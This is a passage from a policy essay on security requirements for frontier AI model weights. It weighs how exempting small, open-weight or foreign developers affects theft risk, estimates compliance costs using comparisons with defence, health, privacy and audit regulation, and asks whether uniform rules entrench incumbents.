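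Bier also observes that small targets can be safe because there are so many of them. An attacker willing to poison a small town's water supply has thousands of towns to choose from, so each is unlikely to be hit. Exempt developers with frontier-scale models are too few to be protected this way. Outsiders know little about any company's actual security, but a thief can read the statute and work out which companies have no duty to protect their weights.

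### How far behind the exempt developer is

The exempt model's value to a thief depends on how far it trails the frontier and on what the thief could download for free. In 2026, CAISI estimated that one Chinese open model was about six months behind the frontier and another about eight. A company whose private model is no better than these has little a thief would want.

If capability doubles every four months, as the UK government's assessment suggests for benchmark tasks, an open model eight months behind the frontier has a quarter of the leading model's capability, and a thief who steals the leader's weights gains the other three quarters. A model *L* months behind has 2^(−*L*/4) of the leader's capability, so its value to the thief, with the leader's set at 1, is (2^(−*L*/4) − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. The next table applies these lags to the example, with the same theft probabilities as before.

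| Exempt developer's lag | Value of its model to a thief | Loss with no rule | Loss with the rule and the exemption | Loss with no exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 1 month | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 2 months | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 4 months | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 6 months | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 8 months | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

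On these assumptions, exempting a developer within a month of the frontier removes all or nearly all of the rule's benefit. If the developer is four months behind, the rule keeps two thirds of its benefit, and at eight months it keeps all of it. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so exempting a developer that can compete with them would probably weaken the rule substantially.

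I put little weight on the exact figures. The doubling time comes from benchmarks, and a thief's benefit may not rise in proportion to benchmark results. CAISI's estimates cover Chinese developers that publish their models, and a small American developer might be closer to the frontier than they are, or much further away.

For some dangers, a model's value to an attacker depends on whether it passes a threshold. Once a model can guide a competent team through making a pathogen, the team may gain little from a better one. Suppose the leading developer reaches that ability in January, a small exempt developer in May and an open model in September. A floor that covered everyone could keep the ability away from thieves for up to eight months. With the exemption, thieves could easily get it from May by stealing the small developer's model, which would be just as useful for this purpose as the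 leader's. The exemption would therefore defeat the floor for the last four of those months.

The same dates show that any rule about weight security can only delay access to the ability. In September anyone can download a model that has it, however well the companies have guarded their own weights. The floor provides several months, and whether they justify the cost depends on whether anyone uses them to prepare vaccines, repair software or persuade the open developer to hold the model back.

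### Thieves who want one company's secrets

A thief who wants a particular company's model won't be satisfied with another's. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, mentions the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. The secrets included designs for Google's own hardware and software for training advanced models. No start-up had the same designs, so start-ups' security made no difference to this theft.

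Employees, too, can steal only what their employer has. If a rule makes it harder for staff at a large company to copy the weights, a dishonest engineer there can't take a small company's files instead without changing jobs. Measures against insiders therefore keep most of their value even if the rule exempts other developers. However, *AI Security Priorities* mentions foreign schemes to recruit employees and to place workers in remote jobs under false pretences, and someone running such a scheme can choose whichever company checks its applicants least.

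Weights are also easier to replace than what the engineer stole. A hardware design is useful partly because it fits everything else the company does, whereas a stolen model can write attack code for someone who has never seen the company's other systems. A state might still want a specific developer's model, for example to look for weaknesses in it because a rival's armed forces use it. No other model would serve that purpose, so protecting that one is worthwhile whatever happens to other developers' models.

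There is no direct evidence on whether weight thieves switch targets, because hardly any thefts are known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It treats leaks separately, which is presumably why it doesn't count the Meta and Mistral cases. Other criminals do switch targets. When British banks introduced chip cards, fraudsters took cloned cards to foreign cash machines that lacked the protection, and fraud on purchases made without a card also rose. Terrorists likewise attacked more businesses and private individuals as governments better protected official and military targets.

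A card fraudster is a fairly good comparison for a crime syndicate, because neither cares whose money it takes, but a poor one for an intelligence agency that has specific targets. The case against exemptions is therefore stronger for a floor at SL3, which should stop syndicates, than for one at SL4, which should stop the ordinary operations of states. This somewhat weakens the argument for exempting small companies from SL3 because of its expense, since an exemption does the most damage at that level.

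### Weights that developers publish

No security floor covers weights that their developer has chosen to publish. In the example, publication makes *p* equal to 1, and the public is exposed to whatever the model can do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that licence terms do little to restrain users once the weights are public, and cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models despite a clause forbidding military use.

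Özcan and colleagues also note that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. This is also a weakest-link problem. The weak link is the company's judgement rather than its security, but the effect on the public is much the same as if the model had been stolen.

How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. A floor would be worth very little if a company published a model that matched the frontier. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at five to 22 months, depending on the task. CAISI's figures for 2026 are six and eight months. The longest lags may have shrunk, but these figures don't establish a steady trend, because the two organisations measured different things and the shortest lag in 2024 was already below both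 recent figures.

The American government seems unconcerned about that possibility. American companies' open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the White House's voluntary review of frontier models, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Semafor reports that the government asks companies to submit other top-tier models 30 days before release.

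I think this exemption is the wrong way round. If officials find a problem in a closed model after its release, the company can still restrict access or withdraw it. With an open model, the weeks before publication are the last chance to act. The exemption may do little harm while American open models trail well behind the frontier, since officials would already have seen closed models with similar abilities. But it covers any open model, however capable, so a company that decided to publish its best model could apparently skip the review.

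Under a strict floor that exempts published weights, a company would break the law by keeping its weights at SL2 but not by publishing them online. Few companies will publish a valuable model to save on security, because they would lose most of what they could charge for it. But companies that earn little from their model might, and these companies also struggle most to pay for SL3.

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, with more openness for safer models. A security floor needs a rule like this, because otherwise the law would protect the most dangerous weights from theft while leaving the company that owns them free to publish them.

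### Developers in other countries

A purely domestic floor in effect exempts foreign developers. Özcan and colleagues found no agreed international standard for advanced AI safety in 2025. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but they mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights. The EU, which has a voluntary code, is the main exception among the places Özcan and colleagues compare.

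For now, the foreign gap is mostly the same as the open-weight gap, because nobody has to break into a Chinese company to get a model it has already published. The remaining danger is private foreign models that are better than the published ones and poorly protected. If such a model is six months behind the American frontier, its value in the earlier table is 0.14, and an American floor would still achieve over 90% of its potential. An allied country with a developer one month behind would be a much bigger problem, but it would also be easier to persuade.

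It also matters who the thief is. A criminal syndicate could steal from a Chinese company as readily as from an American one. The Chinese government has easier ways to get a model from a company on its own territory, so if it breaks into an American laboratory, it is presumably looking for something Chinese companies can't provide. Weak security in China doesn't make that operation less attractive. The common complaint that guarding American weights is pointless while Chinese ones are freely available therefore doesn't hold for the Chinese government, the attacker that most worries Washington.

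Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules to prevent a race to the bottom. Its February 2026 policy also suggests that companies under a credible common regime needn't treat one another as threats to their model weights. Anthropic would set the level of security by the strongest plausible attacker outside the regime. If that reasoning extends to governments, an agreement that the United States and China both trusted could make a lower level sufficient in both countries. Such an agreement is a long way off, and each side would need good evidence that the other wasn't stealing its weights.

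### What developers say about acting alone

The companies with the most to protect doubt that their own security does much good by itself. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions lose much of their social value if others don't take them too. Google takes the same view of the security levels in its April 2026 framework and emphasises it most at SL4. This fits the example with equal models, where protecting one company better adds little if others offer similar capabilities with weaker security.

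Anthropic's February 2026 policy also uses the phrase "collective action problem" to explain why the company stopped promising to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that some measures Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry were previously commitments it made on its own. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which one careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, has not yet arisen.

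These statements deserve some skepticism, because a company that says its own security achieves little also gives itself a reason to spend less. But the argument is partly right. If only one of the four large companies in the example cut its risk from 0.5 to 0.05, a thief who tries all five equally valuable models would still steal at least one 95% of the time, down from 97.5%. A thief who makes one attempt would still target the small company.

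But the argument doesn't excuse weak security at a developer that is clearly ahead, because its rivals' models are much less useful to a thief. Suppose the leader's model is worth 1 and everyone else's is worth 0.4. If the leader alone cuts its risk to 0.05, the expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.24, the same reduction as when the rule, with its exemption, bound all four large companies.

Anthropic's policy partly recognises this by making some commitments depend on its competitors:

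- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed until it has one or loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

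Anthropic's promise to match everyone else is close to what Varian's model predicts for a weakest-link system, where each member keeps up with the others as far as it thinks worthwhile and goes no further. The promise is also fragile because it depends on all competitors with highly capable models, so a single small developer with such a model and poor safeguards would release Anthropic from it. A law that exempted that developer could therefore weaken a large company's voluntary commitment as well as leave that developer's model weights exposed.

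At present Anthropic would have trouble showing that the condition holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to defending their weights against cybercriminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy four more times but had kept the appendix on competitors.

In a footnote to the February policy, Anthropic asks regulators to try to spare smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden". This need not conflict with its warning that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, because the footnote is about which companies have to submit risk analyses. A small company could write fewer reports and still guard its weights as well as a large one.

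## What security compliance costs a smaller developer

A small company can guard its weights as well as a large one only if it can afford to, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SL3, SL4 or SL5 would cost a single company. Claims that a security floor would or wouldn't ruin small developers are therefore guesses.

The closest thing to a price for compliance is an estimate for SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the IFP proposal, Nevo expects full-scale government-owned facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, but that would pay for entire data centres. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports that a one-gigawatt AI data centre already takes nearly $40 billion of capital. Nevo's figure therefore gives little idea of how much SL5 adds to the cost of a data centre that a developer would need anyway.

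RAND notes in its report on protecting research ideas that most frontier developers may already follow practices close to the lower security levels, so the extra cost of meeting those levels would fall mainly on companies that lag behind.

### What a developer has to pay for

Some security costs are nearly the same for every company, while others grow with a company's staff, buildings or computers. The table's examples for buildings and vetting come from the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, so they show the expensive end of the range.

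| Kind of cost | Examples | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| One-off engineering | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; replacements for outside software that the company can't trust | The amount of existing code and the number of systems |
| Buildings and equipment | Shielded rooms and racks; entrances that stop one person following another in; encryption devices on links between sites | The number of sites and machines |
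| Yearly staff and monitoring | Watching for intrusions, vetting employees, screening incoming data | Monitoring grows slowly, vetting with headcount, screening with the amount of data |
| Assessment | An outside assessor's fee; staff time spent gathering evidence | The number of systems and sites, above a minimum |
| Slower research | Waiting for approval; experiments that nobody may run | The number of researchers who need the weights |

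Monitoring is the clearest example of a fixed cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, excluding leave. The SL5 draft also requires people to work in pairs in protected areas. If such an area needs staff around the clock, that takes 8.4 people, or about a fifth of a 40-person start-up and about 0.2% of a 4,000-person company.

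Replacing software can also cost a small company as much as a large one. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that RAND's suggestions for SL5 include using only software that the company wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. A typical researcher relies on a long list of programs, many of which hobbyists maintain. A company that rewrites them has to pay engineers to do it, and the new versions may contain more undiscovered flaws because fewer people use them.

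A large company may well spend more on security engineering than a small one, even though the spending takes a smaller share of its budget. A small company probably has fewer sites to shield and fewer links to encrypt. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code to secure. A start-up can also design its systems around security from the beginning, which IAPS finds simpler and more cost-effective for data centres than adding it later.

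Adding security late can also delay a data centre's opening. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. The estimate concerns delays in general, chiefly waits for permits and grid connections, but pausing construction to add shielding would lose income in the same way. A small developer that rents its computers doesn't bear this cost directly, but it may have to pay higher rent or find that no host it can afford offers the required level of security.

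Responding to a suspected break-in also costs money. FAI notes that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. If a developer rents 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, shutting them down for a day to look for an intruder wastes $960,000. A larger developer with a bigger cluster would lose more, but a start-up that has rented its chips for only three months may not be able to spare a day.

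### Slower research

Researchers worry most that strict security would slow their work, a loss that may never appear in a security budget. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that many people in the field strongly underestimate this slowdown. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running some experiments or using certain tools. They couldn't run other experiments at all, because the results might reveal too much about the weights. They would also see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with.

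The essay suggests that safety research could suffer more than work on making models more capable, since much safety research consists of probing the most advanced model available. It also predicts that the loss will grow as models improve, because the assistant that researchers can't freely use will be better each year. The essay gives no measurements, but still argues that companies building something so dangerous should accept the loss.

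How much research slows down depends on how a company arranges the work. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that dividing up information as strictly as American intelligence programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". The less restrictive draft that she and her colleagues published the next year keeps the weights, and work that needs direct access to them, in the most protected area, and lets AI models run other research experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. It also allows offices far from the data centre to join that network if they meet the same requirements, so engineers don't have to move near the chips.

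A small laboratory might find this separation harder. If the same few people train the model, test it and fix it, most of the technical staff may need access to the protected area. They probably already know about one another's work, though, so rules designed to keep large teams apart would disrupt them less.

Unlike the other costs, slower research costs every developer roughly the same share of its research budget. If security makes researchers 5% less productive, a company with a $100 million annual research budget loses about $5 million of work a year, and one with a $10 billion budget loses about $500 million.

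### The same bill for three companies

Suppose that meeting a security level costs a fixed $50 million a year, an invented figure. The table shows what this would take from three research budgets, first alone and then with a 5% loss of productivity. The last column keeps the productivity loss but cuts the fixed cost to $5 million.

| Research budget | $50 million fixed | $50 million fixed, research 5% slower | $5 million fixed, research 5% slower |
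|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 5.5% | 5.05% |

If the $50 million fixed cost is the only cost counted, the smallest company loses 100 times as large a share of its budget as the largest. Counting slower research as well reduces the ratio to ten, because the largest company then also loses a substantial amount. With a fixed cost of $5 million and the same slowdown, the ratio is about two.

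The case for an exemption depends heavily on the fixed cost of compliance, which nobody has published. A budget of $50 million would pay for 100 security engineers at $500,000 each, which seems far more than a 40-person laboratory would need to reach SL3. The same budget might be too small for SL5, which requires special buildings and could require replacing much of the company's software. Anyone who argues that small developers can't afford security should therefore specify the level.

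### What American defence suppliers pay

American defence contracting offers the best-documented comparison, because thousands of small firms there have to meet the same security requirements as large ones. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the final rule published that October, set three levels according to the information that a firm handles:

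- **Level 1** has 15 basic requirements and covers firms that hold federal contract information, meaning non-public information connected with a government contract.
- **Level 2** has 110 requirements and covers firms that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Depending on the contract, a firm assesses itself or hires an approved outside assessor.
- **Level 3** adds 24 requirements against skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time. Government assessors check it, and according to JD Supra, a legal-news site, a firm must first pass an outside assessment at Level 2.

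A firm with a score of 80% can qualify for Level 2 provisionally if the rule permits the particular gaps. The firm then has 180 days to close them and pass a second assessment. The department estimated that 8,350 medium and large firms would need an outside assessment at this level.

The Department of Defense had already cut the programme from five levels to three. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Final Rule Published*, the department's announcement of the rule, presents the cut as a simplification for small and medium-sized businesses.

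Small firms still faced large bills. The law firm note PilieroMazza's *SBA Commends DoW CMMC Suspension* quotes estimates by the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms. Each certification would cost a small firm about $593,800 if it required an outside assessor, or about $388,600 if the firm could assess itself. A supplier with $5 million in annual revenue would spend 12% or 8% of it, respectively. Certificates generally last three years, so the yearly burden would be lighter if the firm could spread the cost.

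The SBA represents small businesses and wanted the programme changed, so its estimates may be high. They also depend on which costs are counted. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides a small contractor's costs into the assessment, the preparation of evidence and the repair of security gaps. But contracts involving controlled unclassified information already required the 110 measures before CMMC. A firm that had complied would have few gaps to repair, and any other firm would be paying for work its contract already required.

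SecurityInfoWatch's industry commentary *Department of Defense CMMC 2.0 final rule published* argues that the Department of Defense's estimate of assessment costs was too low and that the department should have let firms recover their compliance costs.

The SBA's two figures differ by $205,200, or about a third of the higher one. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, letting a small firm assess itself saves that third but gives up most of the assurance that the firm has done the work. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that compares security rules across American industries, describes a 2019 audit from when contractors still vouched for themselves. The audit found that they didn't consistently follow the rules and that some lacked multifactor authentication. These findings prompted the department to require outside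 assessments for many contractors.

There may not have been enough assessors to carry out the outside assessments. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, puts the number of contractors that need Level 2 at about 80,000. If all of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each assessor would have to handle about 42 a year. GAO's audit *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (March 2026) found that the department had no plan for a shortage. A large company can wait for an assessor more easily than a small one whose next contract depends on the certificate.

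The US Department of Defense suspended the programme's second phase, which was due to begin in November 2026. That phase would have required more than 120,000 small contractors to assess themselves or hire an assessor. CSIS says the perceived effect on small businesses was the main reason for the pause.

When the SBA (2026) welcomed the suspension on 13 July, it said that the pressure had caused many firms "to leave or consider leaving" defence work. The statement doesn't separate the firms that left from those that only considered it, and PilieroMazza's summary mentions only the latter. So there is fairly good evidence that certification is expensive for small suppliers, but only weak evidence that it has driven many of them out.

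Mitch and colleagues found similar complaints before the suspension. Many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that CMMC and the rules for classified work make it hard to enter federal contracting. They often have no security team, and after the initial expense they must keep paying for upgrades, revised plans, assessments and training. Mitch and colleagues conclude that this deters some smaller firms from seeking or keeping defence work. Their sources for these claims are a magazine article, a law firm and a local industry task force, which are better evidence that the complaint is common than of how many firms are deterred.

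The suspension matters for weight security even if few firms ever left, because a requirement that is too burdensome for small firms may lose the political support it needs to stay in force for firms of any size. A security floor for AI developers could fail in the same way. The queue for assessments would be shorter because far fewer companies hold frontier-class weights, but the assessors would need to understand AI systems as well as ordinary security.

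### Flexible rules can cost small firms more

One way to help small firms is to give them an objective and let them choose how to meet it, which can save a lot of money. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps hazardous chemicals in one building on an open campus. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would make the university fence off much of the campus, even though better locks on that building would protect the chemicals more effectively.

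A flexible rule adds work before a firm installs any security measures. The firm has to identify the likely attackers, find its own weaknesses, choose measures, and persuade a regulator or auditor that they are good enough. It has to repeat some of this work whenever the threat changes. A large company has specialists for it, while a small one may have to hire a consultant.

HIPAA, the American law on patient data, requires health care providers to assess their own risks. Smaller providers had difficulty doing so because they lacked expertise and found the rules complex, as Mitch and colleagues report from a 2016 GAO study. The health department supplies templates and interactive tools to help them, but when it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread violations, and many lacked basic safeguards. Not all of these organisations were small, so the audits don't prove that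 the law's flexibility caused the failures.

One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified work were easier to understand and follow because they weren't ambiguous. Other interviewees found fixed rules too rigid. Both can be right, since a fixed list saves a firm the work of analysis but may make it buy things it doesn't need.

For AI developers, this counts against the vaguer duties in current proposals. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would scale its security to the consequences of a breach. Anthropic has a security team that can work out what this means, but a company of 40 might spend months on it and still not know whether a regulator would agree. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 look more burdensome, but the company would at least know what to build.

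The payment card industry's security standard offers a sensible compromise. It lists specific requirements, but a business that has trouble with one can use another measure if it shows that the alternative achieves the same objective. Under a similar rule, a small AI developer could follow the list wherever that was easiest and justify an alternative only where a control didn't suit it. For instance, a laboratory with one computing cluster might propose a simpler arrangement in place of a control designed for several sites.

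### How far the comparison holds

A developer that trains a frontier-class model is much richer than a typical small defence supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites estimates in the same range for training programmes in 2026, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. An SBA-sized bill of $593,800 would be 0.3% of a $200 million annual budget.

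SL3 will cost more than that. If each of its 262 controls cost as much as each of CMMC's 110 requirements, the total would be about $1.4 million, but the controls aren't really comparable, because rebuilding a research system so that staff never handle the weights directly is a far bigger job than adding multifactor authentication. Still, SL3 would have to cost 14 times this crude figure to reach 10% of a $200 million budget.

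In the earlier comparison of three developers, a fixed security cost of $50 million would take 25% of the small firm's $200 million AI budget, 3.3% of the laboratory's and 0.33% of the established firm's.

Even 25% understates the difficulty for the small firm. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that AI chips and related hardware account for roughly half to two thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model. If the small firm spends that share of its $200 million on hardware, it has $67 million to $100 million left for everything else, including researchers, and security would take half to three quarters of that.

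The firm could buy less computing power instead. Taking the whole $50 million from its hardware budget would cut its computing by between 38% and 50%. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, better methods would make up for the cut in about five to eight months. By the same calculation, the established firm would lose about two days, and the small firm would lose about two weeks if security cost only $5 million. These estimates are rough because they assume a year's hardware spending all goes into training one model. An eight-month delay might end the small firm, but a two-week delay is hardly a reason to leave a dangerous model poorly protected.

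Security should take up a smaller share of spending for developers that stay at the frontier as training budgets grow. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Epoch AI figures showing that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a year since 2020. A $50 million security programme is a quarter of a $200 million budget but a twentieth of a $1 billion one. Developers that can't raise budgets that large will drop out of frontier training with or without a security rule.

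For a company that obtains a dangerous model cheaply, security can cost more than training. Sytsma explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that reproducing a capability tends to get cheaper once a developer has demonstrated it. If a model that first cost $200 million to train costs $25 million to train two years later, one year of security at $50 million would cost twice as much as the later training.

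A floor for frontier-class weights probably wouldn't require that spending, because the frontier would have advanced by then. A fixed capability threshold would require it, unless an open model already had the same capability. A fixed threshold is therefore better at covering older dangers, but it is also more likely to cover companies that can't afford to comply.

Other organisations get a frontier-class model without training one. An evaluator with a budget of $10 million might receive a copy of weights that cost $1 billion to produce, and it couldn't pay for a $50 million security programme. It can often avoid the expense by testing the model without taking a copy. A small company that trained its own model has fewer options. If it can't secure the weights itself, it has to pay a host that can or find someone else to cover the cost.

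## Whether uniform rules protect incumbents

A security floor could protect today's leading developers from competition if it takes a quarter of a small developer's budget but only a small fraction of a large one's. Some critics also argue that the leaders ask for regulation for this reason. The two claims need separate evidence, because a rule can protect incumbents without anyone intending it, and a company with selfish motives can still propose a good rule.

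### How a company can gain from a cost

A fixed cost raises the smallest size at which a company can survive. If a developer has fixed costs of *F* a year and keeps a share *m* of its revenue after paying to run its models, it breaks even when its annual revenue is *F* ÷ *m*. The table uses the earlier hypothetical security bill of $50 million a year and an *m* of one half.

| Other fixed costs a year | Break-even revenue without the security bill | Break-even revenue with it | Increase |
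|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $200 million | $300 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | $2.1 billion | 5% |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $20.1 billion | 0.5% |

The cost of complying with the security rules is a serious barrier to entry only if it is large compared with the other costs of entering the industry. Developing a closed frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a newcomer today probably falls between the first two rows.

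*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a dominant firm might welcome such a barrier even if it has to pay too. A firm that tries to ruin its competitors with low prices loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising competitors' costs works sooner, because the competitors cut output and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more, even if nobody goes out of business. It can also cost the dominant firm almost nothing, as in the paper's example of a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals.

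In their model, one large firm sets the price and many small ones follow. The large firm gains if, at its current output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. The price rise follows from their assumptions:

Δ*p* = Δ*c* ÷ (1 + *ε* ÷ ((1 − *σ*) × *ε*ₛ))

Here Δ*c* is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, *σ* is the large firm's market share, and *ε* and *ε*ₛ measure how strongly customers and small firms respond to price. Suppose the large firm has 60% of the market, *ε* is 0.5 and *ε*ₛ is 1. If a rule adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit, the price rises by $4. The large firm therefore profits if the rule adds less than $4 to its own cost per unit.

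Most security costs are fixed. A monitoring team, for example, doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer, so a small developer that stays in business has no new reason to raise its price. A fixed cost therefore helps the leader only if it drives a rival out or keeps one from entering. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt mainly with variable costs.

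Suppose that each year a new rival would take $300 million of a leading company's profit, and a security floor would cost the leader $50 million. On profit alone, the leader should support the floor if the floor has more than a one-in-six chance of keeping the rival out. If the leader already meets the standard, the floor costs it almost nothing, so even a small chance is enough. The leading companies are probably at SL3, so they could support a floor at that level for commercial reasons alone.

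### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some evidence of how a broad rule affects competition. Regulators began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting and measuring their audience. They visited more than 27,000 popular sites throughout 2018 over a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

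A week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, and three quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. By the end of the year both figures had returned to their earlier levels. The effect lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely:

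| Advertising vendors | One week after enforcement | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites' use of vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Market concentration | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The recovery is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have stopped worrying about fines. The study doesn't measure prices, so it can't show whether the large vendors used their stronger position to charge more.

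The main difficulty in applying this finding to AI developers is that the rise in concentration came from customers' choices. A website that passes personal data to a careless vendor takes on legal risk, so a well-known vendor may look safer. A business that buys access to a model doesn't take on the same risk if someone steals the weights. Some customers, such as banks and government agencies, might still insist on a supplier that meets SL3. In that case, a trusted certificate could help a small developer, which would no longer have to rely on its reputation.

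The 17% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a weight-security floor would do. But the study suggests that rules can quickly move business towards big companies, and that the shift may last longer where companies take enforcement seriously.

### An audit rule that spared small companies

American accounting law shows what happens when a rule exempts small firms. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor confirm the assessment. American companies could delay compliance if their public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) was under $75 million. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this cutoff as a natural experiment and found that compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously but also imposed real costs, and on balance reduced the market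 value of small firms.

This supports the complaint that audits are a heavy burden on small companies, but market value is an incomplete measure of whether a rule is worthwhile because it reflects what shareholders gain and lose. Most of the benefit of guarding model weights goes to people who own no shares in the developer, so even an excellent security rule could reduce the developer's market value.

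An exemption can also lead companies to stay small or appear small. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) examined American public companies from 1994 to 2018 around regulatory thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million in public float. Just below each threshold, they found more companies than expected if the number of companies changed smoothly with size, but only in the years when the threshold applied. They found no such excess at made-up thresholds where no rule changed.

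They then estimated the cost of the rules from how far companies went to avoid them. A company slightly over a line can get below it cheaply, while one far above would have to distort its finances too much. For a company somewhere in between, avoidance costs exactly as much as compliance. The journal version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), estimates that each rule costs companies near the thresholds 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. For the median public company, the total is 4.3%.

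Companies got below the lines mainly by replacing equity with debt. Their operations didn't change, so they were no smaller as businesses.

The 2022 version also tests whether these costs explain why fewer American companies go public. Among venture-backed companies, removing all the estimated costs would have raised the yearly chance of a stock-market listing after 2000 from 0.95% to 1.4%, which accounts for only 7.4% of the decline. The costs deterred some companies from listing but didn't noticeably drive listed ones away, perhaps because companies pay part of the cost up front and can't recover it by leaving. Secure buildings and rewritten software are also up-front costs, so a security floor would probably discourage newcomers more than it would drive out existing developers, as critics of uniform rules fear.

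### Where AI developers might bunch

There are too few frontier developers to test for bunching statistically, but the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue has to reach SL3 at a cost of $50 million a year, and it keeps half of each extra dollar it earns. It would give up as much as $100 million in revenue to stay below the threshold, which is an option for a company just above $500 million but not for one that earns $20 billion. A company that expected to earn $550 million would do better to stop at $499 million, perhaps by delaying a contract until January or letting an independent partner make some of the sales.

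The incentive is weaker under the American state laws because they don't require a particular security level, so complying with them costs less. It would grow if a legislature made the duties stricter but kept the exemption.

Appearing small to avoid a rule also does more harm in AI security than in accounting. When a company avoids an audit by borrowing money, its investors lose some assurance about its accounts. A developer that shifts revenue to a partner still has the same dangerous weights but no longer has to protect them.

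A uniform floor also needs a threshold, so abolishing the size exemption wouldn't end bunching. If the floor applied above 10²⁶ training operations, a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ could avoid it by cutting less than 5% of the run's compute, and the model would be nearly as capable. Such cuts matter less if the compute threshold is low and only selects models for testing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

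The two companies that critics mention most often both published proposals for federal law in June 2026, within days of each other. The proposals differ considerably in whom they would cover.

| Subject | OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | "Companies" protect unreleased weights against intruders and insiders | Covered developers run a security programme |
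| Outside checks | "Large frontier developers" hire an auditor every year | Covered developers regularly engage an independent evaluator |
| Small developers | No "unnecessary barriers for startups", but no figures | No duties below its thresholds for compute and for revenue or research spending |
| State laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |

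OpenAI proposes yearly audits only for "large" developers but asks "companies" in general to secure their model weights. Taken literally, this wording would require a small firm with a frontier model to secure its weights but not to be audited. That would be stricter than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which put weight-security duties only on large developers. But OpenAI also wants Congress to build on those laws, so it may have meant the security duty to cover only large developers too. It doesn't define "large."

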